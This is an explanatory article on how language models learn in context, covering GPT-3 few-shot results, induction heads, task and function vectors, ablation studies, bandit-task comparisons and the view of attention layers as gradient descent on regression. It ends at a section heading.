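# In-context learning: its mechanisms, and how agents trained to learn are used to study them

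## In-context learning, learning to learn, and why the two are compared

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to improve at a task from what is in its input, while its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed. It is best known from large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user can give such a model a task by writing out a few solved cases and leaving the last one open:

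```
bread → pain
milk → lait
apple → pomme
water →
```

A good model continues with *eau*. The text the user supplies is called the prompt, and a prompt with worked examples is called a few-shot prompt. This prompt contains no mention of translation, and nobody retrains the model before the next user asks it to sort film reviews.

Researchers still dispute how a fixed network learns in context, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, calls the mechanism an open question. One way to study it is to compare language models with much smaller artificial agents that researchers have deliberately trained to learn.

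Before 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights through further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples of that one task. Prompting alone worked badly. GPT-2, for example, scored 4% that way on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) then reported what its successor, GPT-3, could do. GPT-3 was an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, trained only to predict the next piece of text. The researchers kept the weights fixed and varied only the number of worked examples in the prompt, from none up to as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

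| Task given to GPT-3 | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Removing symbols inserted between letters | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring words spelled backwards | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

The quiz score with many examples beat the best fine-tuned systems of the time. The symbol task is stronger evidence because the researchers made it up. GPT-3 had to turn strings like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into words, which it could rarely do from an instruction alone but did two times in three after a hundred examples. People were surprised that the model could do these tasks without training designed for them, and that examples often helped larger models more.

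GPT-3's results were also uneven. A single example made it worse at LAMBADA, and Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because the model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. It could not reverse the letters of a word, however many examples it was given. It scored 49.4%, about chance, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Later models are far stronger, but they still found it hard to learn from context in early 2026. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from the supplied context, and the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them.

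### Inside a transformer

GPT-3 is a transformer, as are most language models since. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 of a word. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and each layer adds its result to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, through which the layers pass information to later layers. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

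Each layer has two parts. One of them, a small network called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The other is attention, and it alone moves information from one position to another. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To produce its output at position t, the head

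1. multiplies the query at t with the key at each position up to and including t, which gives one score per position;
2. divides the scores by the square root of the keys' length, to keep them in a workable range, and turns them into positive proportions that add up to 1;
3. averages the values in those proportions and adds the result, after one more multiplication, to the residual stream at t.

In symbols, with q, k and v for query, key and value and d for the length of a key, the proportion that position j receives is

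a(t, j) = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_t · k_r / √d), summing over all r ≤ t,

and the average is Σ a(t, j) v_j. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first contributes about 79% of the average and the others about 11% each. So queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what moves. The restriction to positions up to t, the causal mask, keeps the network from using the very token it has to predict.

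The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are part of the weights, so they are the same for every prompt. But the network computes the proportions afresh from each prompt, which allows it to behave differently after different examples even though its weights are fixed.

### Slow learning and fast learning

Two processes in a language model can be called learning, and they run at very different speeds. The slow one is training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time, over billions of tokens, to improve the model's predictions. The fast one happens within a single input and changes only the activations, which are the numbers the network computes to turn that input into a prediction. These activations do not carry over to a new prompt.

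In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes that the weights hold a general procedure and the activations hold what that procedure has extracted from the current prompt. Zhao takes in-context learning to mean that the fixed network infers a hidden rule from a finite set of examples in the prompt and applies it to a new case. A change in output alone does not count as learning, because any model's output changes when its input changes.

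Brown and colleagues describe the arrangement as meta-learning, or learning to learn. Training across many tasks (the outer loop) produces a system that adapts quickly to a new one (the inner loop), and they call the inner loop in-context learning. The idea is older than GPT-3. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, A. S. Younger and P. R. Conwell used ordinary weight training to produce a recurrent network, one that carries an internal state from step to step, whose own method of learning quadratic functions was much faster than the method used to train it. They had set out to produce a learner, whereas nobody arranged GPT-3's text as a series of learning problems. But as Brown and colleagues point out, a single stretch of text sometimes repeats the same small task, as a glossary or a page of sums does. Whatever helps a network pick up such a pattern partway down the page also improves its predictions.

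### Recognising a task or learning one

The word *eau* does not appear in the prompt at the top. The three word pairs cannot have taught the model French; at most they indicated that the answer should be in French. Removing inserted symbols seems more like learning a new task, because the model could hardly do it without examples and probably did not encounter it in training. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompts or recognises tasks it learned in training. They saw these possibilities as a spectrum and suspected that the answer varies by task.

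Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two. They used 16 classification datasets, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and three families of models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights. In one condition, they gave each example a random label from the usual set. The prompt still shows what kind of task this is, but the pairing of texts and labels carries no information, so only recognition can help. In another condition, they kept the pairing correct but replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so the model has to work out the pairing from the examples. Even "0" turned out to be associated with "negative", so they drew a new assignment for every prompt.

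With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance (by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3, with eight examples), and accuracy stayed roughly the same with larger models or more examples. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved steeply as examples were added. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-weight model called OPT matched their own accuracy with ordinary labels. The improvement was less steep on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Gan and colleagues describe a related result by Wei and others, who flipped the labels and found that small models mostly answered as if the labels still had their usual meaning, while larger ones could follow the flip.

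There are also signs of the split inside the network. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis*, scored the attention heads of open models with 3 to 34 billion weights. The heads whose output points towards the set of possible labels are mostly different from the heads that favour the correct label over the others. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed the two abilities through training and found that they compete, and that in-context learning is worse when the competition is stronger.

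This is decent evidence that recognition and learning can occur separately in practice. It doesn't show that they are different in kind, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that handles arbitrary labels might be mapping the pattern onto concepts from its training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Recent work still uses the idea that examples are evidence about a hidden task. For instance, *Beyond Prediction* (2026) examines which components of the task a model recovers from the examples.

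### The two-armed bandit

The two-armed bandit is a standard task for studying how a learner uses evidence, because very little is hidden from the learner. The player chooses between two slot machines ("one-armed bandits", in old slang), each with its own fixed but unknown probability of paying out, and tries to win as often as possible in a limited number of pulls. After each pull, the player sees whether the chosen machine paid out but learns nothing about the other one. A prompt can present the whole game as text by listing the past choices and their outcomes and asking for the next choice. A language model's training text may have included many slot machines, but the model can only learn which of these two pays better from the record in the prompt.

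Take one machine and call its payout probability p. Bayesian updating starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible values of p before the first pull, and reweights each value by how probable it makes the observed outcomes. Suppose the prior is uniform, so that every p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After s wins in n pulls, the plausibility of a value p is proportional to p^s (1 − p)^(n − s), and the average of p under that distribution is

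(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The player can therefore ignore the order of wins and losses and only count them, adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. Before any pull, the estimate is 1/2. After a win, it is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3. If a loss follows, it returns to (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/2.

The same rule has another form, which makes it easier to compare with other learners. Write the reward as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the machine has had n pulls so far, the next one changes the estimate like this:

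new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) / (n + 3).

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and the fraction 1/(n + 3) is the learning rate. In the example, the error for the win was 1/2 and the rate was 1/3, so the estimate rose by 1/6. For the loss, the error was −2/3 and the rate was 1/4, so the estimate fell by 1/6. The rate shrinks as evidence builds up, but it doesn't depend on whether the outcome is a win or a loss, so a learner that uses a different rate for each is not following this rule.

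Estimating each machine's chance of winning is not enough to decide which one to play. Suppose machine A has given one win and one loss, and nobody has played machine B. Both estimates are 1/2. On the last pull, the choice makes no difference. With ninety pulls left, B is the better choice because the player knows less about it. If B turns out to be good, there is time to profit from it, and if not, the player can go back to A. The best play depends on the prior, the goal and how long the game lasts.

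The bandit also blurs the distinction Pan and colleagues drew between recognizing a task and learning one. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over every possible machine and uses the pulls only to narrow down which one it is playing. This is recognition within a known family of tasks, yet most people would call it learning. How much the distinction matters seems to depend on how wide the family is.

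### Why train an agent for comparison

Someone who knows the prior and the goal can compute the best play in a bandit, but nobody knows either for a language model. GPT-3's largest source of text began as 45 terabytes of compressed web pages, and no one can write down the distribution of tasks in them. The goal is also unclear, because a model given a prompt about two slot machines may be producing the choices that win most or the choices that a person in such a text would plausibly make, and these can differ. An odd choice may therefore be a mistake or a sensible answer to a different problem.

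So researchers build a learner for which they do know these things. They pick a distribution of tasks, say bandits with payout probabilities drawn uniformly, and train a small network to collect as much reward as possible over whole games, each with new machines (this is meta-reinforcement learning). Then they fix its weights, so the agent can learn in a new game only through its activations, as a language model does within a prompt. The researchers can check its play against the computed optimum. They then give the language model the same games and compare the choices, as Schubert and colleagues did in 2024. According to Zhao, theorists study in-context learning on linear regression for a similar reason, because the statistically good answers are known there and they can test which algorithm a transformer matches.

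The comparison tests whether the language model and the agent update alike, for example whether a win or a loss shifts their later choices by the same amount. A match would be consistent with both approximating the same best solution. It would be equally consistent with two unrelated computations that happen to agree on slot machines, or with a flaw in how researchers infer updating from choices that makes quite different learners look the same.

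## First explanation: attention heads that match and copy, and vectors that encode the task

When a sequence contains A B and later another A, an attention head called an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. This often helps prediction because text repeats itself. A novel that has mentioned Mrs Dursley, for example, is likely to follow a later "Mrs" with "Dursley" again. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs, and for several years these heads were the prevailing explanation of in-context learning.

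### Matching and copying

At the second A, a head could easily match its query to the key of the first A, but the information it needs is one position further on, at B, and nothing in the token B itself indicates that A came before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers get around this:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of B now holds two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
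2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A produces a query that matches any key carrying "the token before was A". The position of B has such a key, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The value at that position carries the identity of B. The head adds it to the residual stream at the second A, and B becomes more likely as the next token.

The matching in step 2 uses what step 1 wrote, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this. The weights hold only the matching rule and no list of pairs, so the rule also works for tokens that never occurred together in training. Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of one that picks up the position of the earlier A and moves it forward by one. They therefore define an induction head by what it does when they give the model the same string of random tokens twice. On the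 second pass, the head must attend to the token that came next the first time and make that token more likely.

Often A has occurred several times with different successors. The head then averages over all the matches. Take this sequence of nine letters:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | B | A | C | A | B | C | A |
| Token before it | – | A | B | B | A | C | A | B | C |

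At position 9, the head matches positions 2, 5 and 7, which each follow an A. Suppose each match has a scaled score of 5 and every other position a score of 0. The three matches then get about 33% of the attention each, and the other six positions share the remaining 1.3%. The matched positions hold B, C and B, so the average is close to 2/3 B and 1/3 C, which is how often each letter has followed A so far. A head that does this is called a statistical induction head. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports one in small transformers trained on sequences of this kind. Simply counting letters would instead give A a probability of 4/9, even though no A has yet followed an A. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would be more cautious than the head after only three observations, adding one imaginary case per letter and so giving B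 a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 3) = 1/2.

### The abrupt change during training

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They examined snapshots taken during the training of 34 transformers, from one-layer networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning by how much easier prediction becomes as context accumulates, rather than by scores on tasks. To do this, they subtracted the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

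In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. (At 0.4, the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.) Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. During the jump, the models became much better at finishing "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name had already occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

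To test whether induction heads cause the jump or merely appear at the same time, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous position, removing the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. The researchers also ran ablations, in which they switched off components of a trained model. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning they measured came from induction heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, likewise found that a sudden drop in loss coincided with the formation of these heads in a small transformer trained to label items from context. By the end of training, the first layer's heads mattered only through what they passed to the second layer. Cutting their direct route to the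 output lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

The case for large models was weaker, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and at most 15 snapshots of each, so a coincidence in time is weaker evidence. In models with MLPs, in-context learning might also come from MLPs and attention working together, in which case switching off a head does not cleanly measure its importance. Another possibility is that the network learns at that moment how to use one layer's output in another, which could cause induction heads and several other mechanisms to appear at once. The researchers rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

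Olsson and colleagues found heads in the 13-billion-weight model that appear to do more than copy. One attended to the matching word in another language as the model processed a translated sentence. Another handled lines like "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a colour or a month with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Both heads also attended to the right place in repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models run a "fuzzy" version of the same rule, matching things that resemble A and predicting something that resembles B.

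### A vector that encodes the task

A purely literal induction head would fail on the translation prompt from the start of the previous section. The prompt ends with an arrow, and the tokens that followed earlier arrows are *pain*, *lait* and *pomme*, so the head would promote those three French words instead of the correct answer, *eau*. To produce *eau*, the network has to extract what the examples have in common and apply it to "water".

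Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single vector can hold what the examples have in common. One of their illustrations is the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". Their procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and record the vector at the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
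2. Give the model a new prompt that contains only "Corn →".
3. At layer L, overwrite the arrow's vector with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

The dummy query keeps the answer for corn out of the vector, and the new prompt contains no examples for the later layers to use. The researchers tried different values of L on separate data and kept the best, which was at a similar intermediate depth in all the models. They tested seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights on 18 simple tasks, such as naming the capital of a country or giving the next letter of the alphabet. With the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the vector nor the examples, they reached only 10–20%.

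A vector can be enough for the model to perform a task even if the model doesn't normally use it, so Hendel and colleagues left the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the inserted vector in 77% and 78% of cases. So the later layers rely mostly on the vector, though perhaps not entirely. The researchers also converted task vectors directly into probabilities over words. For French-to-English translation, "English" was among the ten most probable words, although it did not appear in the prompt.

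Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a similar object by starting from individual attention heads. For each task, they average a head's output over many prompts with correct examples. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, which destroys the pairing, and measure how far the head's average output can repair the damage:

score of a head = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced by its average) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt).

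If the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. A shuffled prompt still shows which kinds of answer are possible, as the random labels in Pan and colleagues' experiment did, so a high score indicates that a head supplies information that only the correct pairing of inputs and answers can show. A few heads score far above the rest. The researchers sum these heads' average outputs for a task to get the task's function vector, then add that vector to the residual stream in another prompt.

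Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeated the procedure on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They summed the outputs of the top 2% of heads and added the resulting vector a third of the way up the network. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. It failed in Pythia 2.8B, one of a family of open models for research, which they tentatively attribute to the small size of the model's heads.

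### Switching off one kind of head

By 2024, induction heads and function-vector heads were two candidate mechanisms for few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared them by giving every attention head in 12 models a score for each type. The top 2% of heads on each score were almost entirely different, with no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the other five. But heads that ranked high on one score also tended to rank high on the other, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile.

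They then switched off between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average across tasks, and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. They chose the function-vector heads using a separate set of 26 tasks, so that the test would not favour those heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference was greater in larger models. Removing induction heads still hurt accuracy more than removing random heads.

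Some of that harm could come from heads that do both jobs, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations of each kind while sparing the top 2% of heads for the other kind (about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B). In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads then did about as little damage as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights.

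This is a serious problem for the claim that induction heads do most few-shot learning in large models, but it doesn't contradict what Olsson and colleagues measured. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens instead of task accuracy, the result reversed, and induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million weights. The two papers used "in-context learning" to mean different quantities.

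Induction heads may still matter for how function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appear around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and gradually change, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. Few-shot accuracy also starts to rise when induction heads appear, long before function-vector scores do. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that first learning to match and copy helps the model learn the more abstract mechanism.

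In other ablations, induction heads matter more. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2025) removed a small number of these heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, close to chance, and the examples hardly helped any more on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that do both jobs. They may be right, but they did not test these two models.

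Which heads matter also depends on the type of task. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) separated heads in Llama-2-7B that copy exact tokens (token heads) from heads that copy the meaning of a word (concept heads). Without the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings, but it lost much less on tasks about meaning. Removing the concept heads quickly made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, though it could still copy tokens. This supports part of Olsson and colleagues' fuzzy version, since matching by meaning contributes to translation. But much of that contribution comes from concept heads, which a test with random tokens would be poor at finding.

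### Training a model with little reason to copy

All these ablations remove heads from a trained model, so they can't show whether induction heads were necessary during training. To test this, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with a billion weights each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one of them, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair, such as "leys" in the second "Dursleys". This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and removed most of the reward for copying.

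After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random string 93.7% of the time, and the altered model 13.3%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference (93.5%), so the effect depended on which tokens were ignored. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point scored above 80% on matching. Only one head in the altered model did, and that model did not show the abrupt change.

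Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that generally require an answer not found in the examples, such as giving Cairo for Egypt after two other countries and their capitals. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one may already appear in an example. When the researchers excluded examples containing the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the altered one rose to 22.1%. Evidently some of the ordinary model's success came from copying. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model and still mattered for these tasks.

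The study also found that the jump in Olsson and colleagues' measure disappears, even in the ordinary model, when one looks only at tokens that copying could not predict. The jump therefore seems to mark when a model learns to copy, and it is a poor guide to when a model learns to produce new answers from examples. I would not conclude from this that matching is unnecessary.

The altered model kept some weaker matching heads, and both models were still poor at the tasks. The main comparison uses only one training run of each kind, though a pair of 2.8-billion-weight models showed similar trends.

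### From examples to a vector, and from the vector to an answer

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, narrowed down where the task information sits. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples shared a factual relation, along with corrupted versions that broke the pattern. Copying only 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions (directions chosen to fit the tasks) from the intact run into the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the remaining directions restored none. Inserting the part that belonged to another relation shifted the answers towards that relation. Tang and colleagues caution that copying activations in this way can change a model's answers without showing how the model normally produces them, and they do not claim to have found the whole circuit.

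How the examples produce the vector is less clear. Hendel and colleagues did not explain it, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the process as poorly understood. That paper conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the individual examples. This would be consistent with attention, which computes weighted sums, but it leaves open what sets the weights. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) attributes them partly to keys. Examples that make the task unambiguous have keys closer to the final query, so they receive more attention. When the researchers disrupted those keys, attention instead followed a general bias toward certain positions, such as recent ones.

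The second half of the process, getting from the vector to an answer, depends heavily on training. A vector for "translate into French" contains no dictionary, so *eau* must come from the weights of later layers. Hendel and colleagues' tasks all have single-token outputs and use knowledge a model could have learned beforehand. Their results are therefore good evidence about how a model recognises a task, but much weaker evidence about how it learns a new one, such as an arbitrary pairing of reviews with symbols.

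A bandit game needs that kind of learning, and a statistical induction head could do some of it. Suppose the record reads "A win, B loss, A win, A loss" and the next entry begins with "A". The tokens that followed A are win, win and loss, so a head that attended to them equally would predict a win with probability 2/3. The Bayesian rule gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 3/5. A head that weighted each win twice as heavily as each loss would predict a win with probability 4/5, and judged by its predictions alone, it would look like it was updating asymmetrically.

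Choosing a machine takes more than this. Before the choice, the record does not end in an A or B that an attention head could match, and the two estimates alone do not determine the best choice. A vector that encodes "this is a bandit game" does not contain the choice either, so other parts of the network would have to compute the choice from the record.

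## Second explanation: a learning algorithm carried out by the layers

A transformer could also learn from a prompt by running a standard learning algorithm, with each layer fitting the examples a little better than the one before. This would explain how a model learns a rule that did not appear in its training, which copying and task vectors do not explain well. The main tests of this idea use linear regression, where researchers can compute the best possible answer.

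### Regression in a prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights only on regression problems. For each problem, they drew a hidden list w of 20 random numbers. They then drew inputs x₁, x₂, ..., each also a list of 20 random numbers, and computed the answer to each as y = w · x (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). The transformer received x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ... as vectors, not text, and had to predict each y from everything before it. Every prompt used a new w, for a total of about 32 million during training.

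The standard solution is least squares, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples so far. If several values of w fit equally well, it picks the shortest. These data contain no noise, so least squares recovers w exactly after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

Memory cannot account for this, because a network that stored every w from training and used the best one for each new problem would still have had an error of around 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on only 10,000 different values of w. It did about as well as the original, although the best stored w would have given an error of about 0.5. The original model also stayed reasonably accurate when they added noise to the examples or drew the final input from a different region than the rest.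 Using the same method with other training problems, they produced transformers that learned small decision trees from 100 examples better than the usual tree-fitting algorithms did.

So the network had learned some general procedure for regression. Its accuracy doesn't reveal which one, since different algorithms can arrive at the same answer. (Least squares is also what a Bayesian who knew how the lists were drawn would predict.)

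### One gradient step in one layer

Gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. It measures the error on some data, finds the small change to the weights that would reduce the error fastest, and takes a step in that direction. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can do the equivalent of one such step on the examples in the prompt.

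Suppose there are n examples and the current guess is w. Half the average squared error is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)².

A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by

Δw = (η/n) Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ) xᵢ.

If the guess starts at zero, the term w · xᵢ disappears and the new guess is (η/n) Σ yᵢ xᵢ. Its prediction for a new input is therefore

(η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query).

Linear attention is attention without the softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions. A linear attention head weights the values by the raw scores and outputs Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q). If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the answers yᵢ, the query is x_query, and the last multiplication in the head is by η/n, then the layer outputs exactly the prediction above without explicitly computing w.

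Take two examples with one number each, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and ask for the answer to 3. With η = 0.4, the head computes

(0.4/2) × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6,

which is right for the rule y = 2x. An ordinary softmax head with the same keys and values would put about 95% of its attention on the second example and return 3.9. An average of 2 and 4 can never exceed 4, so that head would need help from other parts of the network to reach 6.

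One step was enough here because 0.4 happens to be the ideal learning rate for these two inputs. The rate is fixed in the weights, so it does not adapt to the prompt. Given the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the same head would output 12.

A smaller learning rate is safer but needs more steps, which more layers can provide. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer subtracts from every yᵢ the amount its step added to the prediction for xᵢ. The next layer takes the same kind of step on what is left. With η = 0.2, the first layer moves the implicit guess for w from 0 to 1 and leaves the examples as (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second layer adds 0.5 to the guess and leaves (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The prediction for x = 3 is 3 after the first layer, 4.5 after the second and 5.25 after the third, and it approaches 6 with more layers.

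### What training finds

The construction shows that a transformer with suitable weights can represent gradient descent. It does not show that training produces such weights, or support the much stronger claim that ordinary language models use them.

To test the second claim, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten examples of ten numbers each. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best fixed learning rate. After a correction for scale, its weights were also almost identical to the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that worked just as well. When the researchers made the inputs larger than in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. This is good evidence, because two different algorithms tuned to the same problems could easily make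 different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that one layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step in this kind of task.

This construction requires each example's input and answer to share one token, but in a real prompt they are separate. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also trained a two-layer network on alternating inputs and answers. The first layer learned to combine each input with the answer that followed, and the network's error then dropped to that of one gradient step. The first layer needed the softmax to learn this. The arrangement resembles the two-layer circuit behind an induction head.

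Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. A five-layer network beat five steps of it, and von Oswald and colleagues could match the network only with a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps. Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, because a learning rate small enough for the first direction is too small for the second. GD++ shrinks the inputs more in the first direction. If their summed squares are 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, a transformation of strength 0.1 changes these to 1.44 and 0.81, and a single learning rate then works fairly well for both.

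Later theory found similar corrections. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) showed that the best single linear layer takes a gradient step adjusted to the statistics of the training problems, such as how much the inputs vary in each direction. In his master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied a two-layer network that uses the same weights in both layers and takes inputs of two numbers. The best weights only rescale the gradient when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotate it when there are 15 or more. The algorithm that training should produce therefore depends on the architecture and the length of the prompt, even in a problem this small.

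Ekin Akyürek and others studied the same question in parallel with von Oswald and colleagues, using a more elaborate construction that spreads one gradient step over several layers. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) reports that Akyürek's group found small trained transformers behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like least squares. A network with few layers might only be able to take a few rough steps, while a larger one can get close to the best answer, though not necessarily by gradient descent.

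Newton's method is a faster alternative. In the example above, least squares sets w to the average of xy divided by the average of x², or 5/2.5. Newton's method finds 1/2.5 without dividing, by repeatedly replacing a guess m with m(2 − 2.5m). Starting from m = 0.2, it gives these predictions for the input 3, next to those of gradient descent with η = 0.2:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
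|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4th | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5th | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, whereas Newton's method squares it, when the error is measured as a fraction of the correct answer. Newton's method is called second-order because it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In work first released in 2023, Deqing Fu and others read out a trained transformer's prediction after each layer and compared these predictions with the steps of both algorithms. The transformer improved at about the pace of Newton's method, and gradient descent needed far more steps to reach the same accuracy.

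Garg and colleagues' results also rule out the simplest version of the gradient account for their 12-layer network. One method they compared it with averages yᵢxᵢ over the examples and uses the result as w, which is one gradient step from zero with η = 1. This method did far worse than the transformer. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives weights with which linear attention computes the exact least-squares solution for a simple regression task. On regression, then, training does produce recognisable algorithms, but only the shallowest networks can accurately be described as doing gradient descent.

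### Does a language model do this?

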